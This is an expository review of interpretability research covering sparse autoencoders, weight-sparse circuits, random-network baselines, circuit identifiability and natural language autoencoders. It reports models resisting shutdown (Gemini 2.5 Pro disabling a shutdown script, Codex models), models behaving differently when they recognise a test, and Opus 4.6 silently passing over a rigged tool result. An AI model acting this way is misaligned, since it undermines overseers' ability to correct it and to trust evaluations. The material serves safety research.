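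Scoring the labels automatically doesn't solve the problem. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE with 100,000 features. Of these, 99,000 each detect one particular pair of adjacent words, while the other 1,000, which nobody can interpret, do all the reconstruction of the activations. This SAE would get an excellent average score for interpretability because 99% of its features have accurate labels, but those labels would explain almost nothing about what the model represents. The team therefore recommends giving more weight to features that are active more often.

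Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial data whose true features they know. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading SAE designs this way. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the features that produced it. DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 trying to improve reconstruction.

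### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

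They recommend that a project start from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly matter for safety if researchers reached it, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't measure progress on that goal directly because those models don't exist yet, so the next step is to find a proxy task on a current model. They could take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test and see whether an intervention removes the difference. Another proxy task is to train a model to have a hidden goal and then ask researchers who don't know the goal to find it.

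The team admits that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that openly write that they are about to lie, but miss every strategic deception. The researchers suggest regularly asking whether success on the proxy task would still change anyone's mind about the real goal.

The team's last piece of advice is to try easy methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering. In one of its own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems after being told that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, rather than driven by self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown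 took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The team regards its own work on SAEs as an example of what goes wrong without proxy tasks. In 2024 it found designs that gave a lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features, but it could not tell what a given error meant for practical uses. It also points to the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, in which Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAE features. Nanda (2025) was much blunter in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk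 about the change, than the team's written account, and said that the field's ambitious work had been useless for that problem.

The team concluded that even coming close to full reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach". SAEs leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate for removed components, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads, which makes it hard to learn anything from removing one. Newer models reach their answers through long written reasoning and the use of other software, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what they do. The researchers suspect that a network has some readable structure that accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They think nearly all of the field's successes come from the readable part. Understanding that part is enough for many purposes,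 but not for ruling out deception that depends on the tail.

The team still works on models' internals and has not abandoned SAEs, which it considers powerful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. It would welcome a complicated method that beat simple ones on a task that matters. It also accepts research driven by curiosity, but tries to check after about two weeks whether the work has produced anything. It thinks some people should continue with reverse-engineering, as one bet among several. In its post, the team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether its change of strategy amounts to giving up, then concedes that in a strictly technical sense it does.

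### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Writing for himself and not for OpenAI, he argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely.

His first reason is that partial evidence can mislead people who don't know what they are missing. He compares it to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which may give the programmer a wrong picture of what is happening. A debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run, often reveals several false assumptions at once. This problem would matter most for a question such as whether a model is scheming, because an innocent model and a deceptive one may behave in the same way.

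He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers can't predict when a safety method will fail if they don't know why it works. Knowing the reason gives them a better chance of noticing which changes to a model would break the method.

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that researchers need objective feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. One test is to replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. Another is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. By his account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though it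 also suggests that the goal is far away.

Researchers who commented on the post disagreed about whether full understanding is possible. One argued that a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and that answering just one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. A supporter of pursuing full understanding replied that pragmatic methods are also limited. They tend to find a warning signal and then select for models that don't show it, which can favor models that hide it. The supporter argued that someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly.

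### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao's main evidence was *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study that he and five colleagues at OpenAI had published the month before. They forced most of the weights in small models to be zero during training, so that the models would be less tangled from the start, instead of trying to untangle a finished model.

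The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each table, positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually reduces the share to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron that could have read from 2,000 entries of the residual stream would then read from two on average. With so few inputs, it can't easily mix many concepts.

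To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was replaced with average values from the whole training set. This is a stricter test than the one for the name circuit, where the averages came from similar sentences. The circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

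One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has nine connections, and the whole mechanism fits in a few lines:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
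3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and the researchers used their explanation of it to predict when the model would fail. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them, and treats a high average as a list within a list. For example, if an opening bracket counts as 1, everything else as 0, and the threshold is 0.15, then after ten tokens a simple list has an average of 0.1 and a nested one 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a simple one. The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than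 most circuit studies offer, because the researchers used the mechanism to find an error they would otherwise have had little reason to look for.

These were favourable cases. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. Only the quotation circuit is nearly separate from the rest of its model, and it uses nine of the 41 connections its parts have. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task. Gao also acknowledges that neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

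In his reply to the pragmatic post, Gao describes these circuits as orders of magnitude simpler than GPT-2 small's circuit for names. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, while the new ones need about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the tasks are different, and OpenAI built its models to be easy to interpret, as he partly concedes. The sixteenfold difference is a fairer comparison because it comes from applying the same search to the same tasks in both kinds of model.

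Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model can make up for this, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues say the method will not produce a leading model or fully explain one.

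They suggest two ways around this. One is to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, in the hope that the same mechanisms recur in larger models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In the first test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to a four-layer ordinary model. That model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark where it should have produced a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that some signals correspond between the two models, but not that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

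*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights in these models. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model used for comparison.

### Finding concepts that nobody had named

The main defence of SAEs accepts DeepMind's result. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the disappointing experiments all begin with a known concept. Researchers set out to detect harmful intent, for example, or to make a model talk about a bridge, and there are many good ways to do that. In their view, SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts.

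Their clearest example uses a large set of news headlines and a record of how much attention each one got. Movva and others trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted attention, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain subject do better. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods of finding topics, and human raters found them more helpful. Similar studies have found facts that few people would have thought to check. One found that the larger of two open models, OLMo 2 13B, was better than the smaller one at using old spellings in historical texts. Another found that people whose ratings developers use to train chatbots tended to give lower ratings to answers that emphasised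 environmental sustainability.

SAEs can be expected to do better here than as monitors. A monitor that misses half of the harmful prompts has failed, but a feature that misses half of the relevant headlines can still suggest the right idea. Researchers can then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE.

Still, the evidence that SAEs help with discovery is weaker than the evidence against using them for detection, because fewer studies of discovery have compared them with simple alternatives. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on rhymes and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those findings show that features can reveal an unexpected mechanism, but not that a simpler method would have missed it. When Kantamneni and colleagues made such a comparison, they could find accidental patterns in a dataset about as well with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts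 it scored highest. Smith and colleagues think this would probably have worked for their question marks too, though they aren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the SAE.

The division between known and unknown concepts isn't perfect either. DeepMind's team mentions a study in which SAEs detected personal information better than other methods, although they did worse when all the text was in English. But the two sides agree on most of the facts and nearly agree on what SAEs are good for. DeepMind's team decided that these strengths didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into SAEs, while Peng and colleagues think they open up a wide range of uses, many of them in social science and medicine rather than AI safety.

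### The argument in 2026

By 2026, the division between pragmatic and ambitious research had become a standard way of describing the field. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, describes an event at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning planned partly as a debate between the two approaches. The previous workshop in the series drew more than 600 people.

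In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argued that nobody could have planned the work of Newton or Darwin around its expected benefits, and complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on deep understanding. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course openly and said the outcome had been foreseeable for years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers judge every project by whether it beats methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

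Barez and colleagues compare pragmatic and ambitious research without favoring either. They rate pragmatic research as quick to produce benefits and easy to apply to large models, but only moderately robust against a model that deceives its overseers. They rate ambitious research as slow and hard to scale, but highly robust. That high robustness rating describes what a complete explanation would offer if researchers had one. Pragmatic research has the stronger record on current models because its results include the Sonnet 4.5 audit, while the best complete explanations cover only a few simple tasks in small models. Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction in December 2026.

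Most of this took place on research forums and at conferences, but Nanda explained his change of view to a wider audience in July 2025, in a long interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. According to the episode's introduction, identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", as long as other safety methods fill the gaps. This is a far more modest claim than talk of knobs and microscopes. The numbers are only illustrative, and even at those rates researchers would miss about one in five occurrences of the model's concepts.

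## Tests on untrained networks and the limits of what an explanation can prove

In 2009, neuroscientists presented a conference paper about scanning a dead salmon's brain. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). A standard analysis of the scans found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the pictures.

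The researchers wanted to draw attention to a statistical mistake. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) explains that a typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels. If an analysis tests each voxel separately, with a one in 1,000 chance of a false response each time, it will report about 130 false responses on average. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each voxel. The simplest correction keeps the chance of even one false response below 5% by lowering the threshold for each test to 0.05/130,000, or about four in ten million. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports that when the team reanalysed the salmon data with a check of this kind, no active regions remained.

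Interpretability researchers can run a similar test more easily than neuroscientists. They can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which removes everything it learned in training, and repeat the analysis. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, that explanation can't be evidence of something the network learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream at different layers. They compared five versions of each model:

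- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained table of weights
- the same, but with the trained tables for the first and last steps left in place
- the model as it was just before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

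The researchers picked 100 features at random from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each feature from the text that activated it. The model was then given passages with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. On other common measures, such as how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, the trained and random versions were generally closer to each other than either was to the control.

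This can happen because a random network still passes on a lot of information about its input. Its layers turn each word's vector into another one that still depends heavily on the word, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing about days. If the input to a single table of random weights, W, is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z contains the strengths and D the directions, then the output is Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of the same features in new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make such structure easier for an SAE to find, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

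The features did differ in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens, which the researchers measured using entropy. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so most of their features probably just identified particular words.

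The study therefore undermines high average scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. It does not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. They first released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, the title that Korznikov and colleagues cite. The later title, which identifies the metrics as the problem, fits the evidence better. The study also does much less to weaken the case for features supported by other evidence. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to photographs, and a random network has no way of connecting a photograph to a name.

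### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make such comparisons routinely, and should treat every explanation as an estimate that could be wrong. The proposal asks them to specify three things in advance: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then

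L(e) = average over the questions q of the error between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q.

For a probe, the questions might be whether each of 1,000 reviews is positive, and the admissible explanations would be all possible directions. For a circuit, a question might be what the model outputs when researchers switch off everything outside the circuit. They would report the remaining error, how much the explanation changes with different data or settings, and which alternatives they have ruled out.

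The basic test compares the real network with B randomised ones. If T is the score on the real network, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomised networks reaches T, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The comparison therefore needs few networks and, for an existing model, no new training of the model itself.

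The paper tests three probes this way, comparing each with probes on 100 randomised networks. The first uses activations from BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. The probe did far better than guessing at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on randomised versions of BERT at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Words such as "terrible" are in the input, and a probe can pick them up even from random activations, so this experiment couldn't show what training had added.

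The second probe identifies parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised versions, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline, which always guesses the most common answer.

The third experiment predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Other researchers had presented this experiment as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. The trained vectors for the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variance in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers increased it slightly. So the trained layers do add some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

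Each of these comparisons addresses only the question it was designed for. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary ones. A test of whether a method is useful also needs a comparison, such as the linear probe in DeepMind's study. The proposal exempts exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses. Much of the research on features is exploratory in this sense, though people often cite it as if it had tested a hypothesis.

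### Two circuits for one function

Better statistics won't help researchers choose between explanations that fit all the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the tests researchers have agreed on.

A network with four neurons shows how this can fail. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The neurons are

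p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), r = ReLU(a − b), s = ReLU(b − a),

and the network answers "true" if the total p − 2q + r + s is above 0.5.

| a | b | p | q | r | s | p − 2q | r + s | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

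Suppose a researcher sets r and s to zero. The total is then p − 2q, which still gives the right answer for every input. The researcher concludes that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and rules out the case where both are. A colleague sets p and q to zero instead, finds that r + s also gives the right answer every time, and concludes that the network looks for a without b, or b without a. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and both have two neurons, so a preference for smaller circuits doesn't decide between them.

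*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for an even simpler network, in which two neurons copy the same input and either is enough to produce the output. Each neuron is a perfect circuit on its own, and so is the pair. The two single-neuron circuits are the smallest, and no rule that treats the neurons alike can choose between them.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

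In an earlier paper from the same group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that every gate's value followed correctly from the ones before it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

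They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR at the depth they considered. To test whether a group of neurons matched a step of the algorithm, the researchers replaced that step's value, in both the algorithm and the network, with its value on another input. The group counted as a match only if the two outputs agreed every time. This test is stricter than the ones applied to most circuits. They found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms, with at least one for each.

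As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations found in the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the algorithm search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm search.

These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. The search counts two circuits separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the definition of conflicting explanations includes the same algorithm found in two places. A count of substantially different explanations would be much lower, though still above one, since both algorithms tested had perfect matches.

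It is not known whether language models have the same problem. When the researchers trained one network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. They had expected this, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. A language model does many things, so it may have less room for duplicate mechanisms than a network that only computes XOR. But it is also much larger, and GPT-2 small has backup heads for copying names. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should have to show it. This is reasonable, since researchers have already had to revise explanations of networks for group operations.

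### What "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability" proves

SAEs and transcoders are stand-ins for parts of a model, and researchers normally test how well they match those parts on ordinary text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) examines how bad the match can get on inputs close to that text. It presents a set of attacks and a method that can guarantee a limit on a stand-in's error. It does not prove that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless, although its title suggests such a proof.

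The attacks test whether a feature-based explanation still holds when the text is reworded. Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, chose an ambiguous word in each, and paraphrased the text before it. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features the two sets share by the number that appear in either. If ten of the 20 stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

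For an SAE on GPT-2, the index in the worst layer was 0.27 after the mildest change (about eight or nine shared features) and 0.05 after the strongest (about two). This SAE had the worst results of the nine stand-ins tested. A transcoder on the same model scored 0.70 after the mildest change and 0.38 after the strongest, and an SAE on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.62 and 0.33.

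These numbers don't measure the effect of rewording a sentence. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases, drew a box around them by taking the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, and searched the box for the point that changed the features most. If two paraphrases have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence.

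The same applies to the paper's main example, a request to explain how to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. The paper presents this as a case where a synonym hides a dangerous request from a safety auditor who reads the features. According to the appendix, the possible changes included replacing "someone" with "somebody", but a search inside the box, rather than this replacement, pushed all four biology-related features out of the top eight. The example shows that a vulnerable point exists near the sentence, but not whether an attacker could reach it by typing.

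The model may also have interpreted the paraphrased text differently, in which case the features should change too. Even the mildest paraphrases changed GPT-2's most likely next word 21% of the time.

The formal part concerns the size of the stand-in's error. For a transcoder TC that replaces an MLP, Ladner and Althoff look for a number δ such that

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every point h in the box.

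Researchers can't test every point because there are infinitely many, so they calculate with ranges. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and a feature computes 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. Its lowest possible value is 1.8 − 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, and its highest is 2.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.8. Since the lowest value is positive, the feature is active throughout these ranges. Repeating this calculation for each step gives a range for the final error.

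The paper's one proposition is that the method is sound. If the program reports that the error never exceeds δ, then that holds for every point in the box, and the program can establish this in a practical amount of time. The true worst error may be much smaller than δ, because ranges widen more than necessary as they pass through the network. Attacks give a lower bound on the worst error, since any error they find actually occurs in the box.

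In layer 1 of GPT-2, the guaranteed upper bound on the SAE's error was typically below 1, about as much as the paraphrases themselves changed the model's activations. The bound grew in later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so loose calculation can't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff consider the SAE arguably too inaccurate in later layers for meaningful interpretation.

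They then retrained the SAE for layer 6 to keep its error small over the whole box. This lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%, to a median of around 50, and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. It also made the SAE slightly worse at reconstructing ordinary activations. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

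The assumptions only partly match current practice. The SAEs and transcoders are public ones that researchers use, but the models have at most 2.6 billion parameters. The guarantees cover one layer at a time, and combining them into a guarantee for a whole model is still only planned. The paper doesn't cover the cross-layer transcoders behind Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the corrections in those graphs give no information about a slightly different prompt.

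The guarantee also covers only a stand-in's output, so it wouldn't rule out a shortcut like the one in the Dallas example.

### What interventions can settle, and when uniqueness matters

Researchers can often rule out a false explanation by testing it on interventions as well as ordinary inputs. In the XOR network, they could set both inputs, a and b, to 0 and force r to 1, its value when only a is 1. The total becomes 1, so the network answers "true", but an explanation based only on p and q predicts "false". Forcing p to 1 refutes the other account in the same way. An explanation that leaves out only s passes both tests but fails when they force s to 1. Only the circuit with all four neurons gives the right answer for these three interventions and the four ordinary inputs.

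*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that this works in its two-neuron example. It also proves that if some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions never increases the number of candidates that do. The right interventions to try are obvious with four neurons but harder to identify in a language model, which may use different pathways in different contexts. A demanding test also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since the 159 matches in the XOR experiment had passed every intervention in their test.

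Another reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and science uses both. Méloux and colleagues also describe a dispute over a method that locates a concept by intervening on activations. Critics objected that the intervention could work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and change the model's behaviour, which was their goal.

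The importance of having a unique explanation depends on how it will be used. Either account of the XOR network is good enough to predict its answers. But suppose the function were dangerous, and an engineer tried to remove it by disabling p and q, based on an explanation that had scored perfectly on the standard test of faithfulness. The network would still give the same answers through r and s.

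## Translating a model's internal activity into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce features and diagrams that people have to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods whose output is in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the Jacobian lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to output. Researchers have got useful clues about strange behaviour in real models from both methods, and Anthropic described both as ways to learn what Claude is thinking. However, NLAs regularly produce made-up claims, and neither method traces the circuit behind an answer.

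### From an activation to text and back

An NLA works like a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle. It encodes an activation as ordinary English instead of a list of feature strengths, then rebuilds the activation from the English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for Claude Opus 4.6 and several smaller models. Each NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats five steps:

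1. Run the original model on some text and record the residual stream vector h at one token, typically about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Rescale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into the prompt of the first copy, the verbaliser, at a place where the model would normally see a word. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbaliser writes an explanation.
3. Give only this explanation to the second copy, the reconstructor, which turns it into a new vector, ĥ.
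4. Calculate the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make the error smaller, and reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small error.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, because it picks its words by random sampling. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the activation h is (0.8, 0.6). If the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.8) from one explanation, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it produces (0, 1) from another, the error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so training favours the first explanation.

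The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. With an average error of 0.1 and an average squared distance of 0.4, the score would be 0.75. The finished NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

A copy of the model without further training writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helped keep the explanations readable.

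The method takes a lot of compute. For a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The trained NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and transcripts in real audits are often longer.

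### Why the explanations can be false

Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor reproduces the vector accurately, whether or not the explanation is true, so even a false statement can help. When the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on a passage about Korean history, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name was wrong but on topic, so it probably still helped the reconstructor produce a vector for Korean history.

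The verbaliser is also a complete language model with plenty of its own knowledge. It could draw a conclusion from the activation that the original model never drew, and report it as part of that model's state. A linear probe is too simple to do much of this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. The explanations became more informative on all five during training, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They also paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code.

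The NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training did not lower that rate. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that appeared at several nearby tokens was more reliable than one that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

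These accuracy tests all concern the input text, which anyone can read. They don't show how often the NLA is wrong about what the model plans or suspects, which is what an auditor wants to know.

The researchers edited explanations and looked for an effect on the model. Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, ended the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor to get two vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. One line ended "a mouse in a house of a cat", and the intervention worked only about half the time.

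A push towards the word "mouse" might have had this effect even if the model had planned nothing. In a second test, the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often than with a random push of the same kind. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat, so this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

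### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but not the answers, and they later found such examples. This independent confirmation makes the case the method's most convincing success.

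In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone.

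The finding that received the most attention came from the blackmail test described earlier. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail anyone. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such signs in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. Another model judged whether each explanation treated the situation as a test, and its judgments matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 examples. The researchers flagged a transcript if at least one of its explanations was judged positive.

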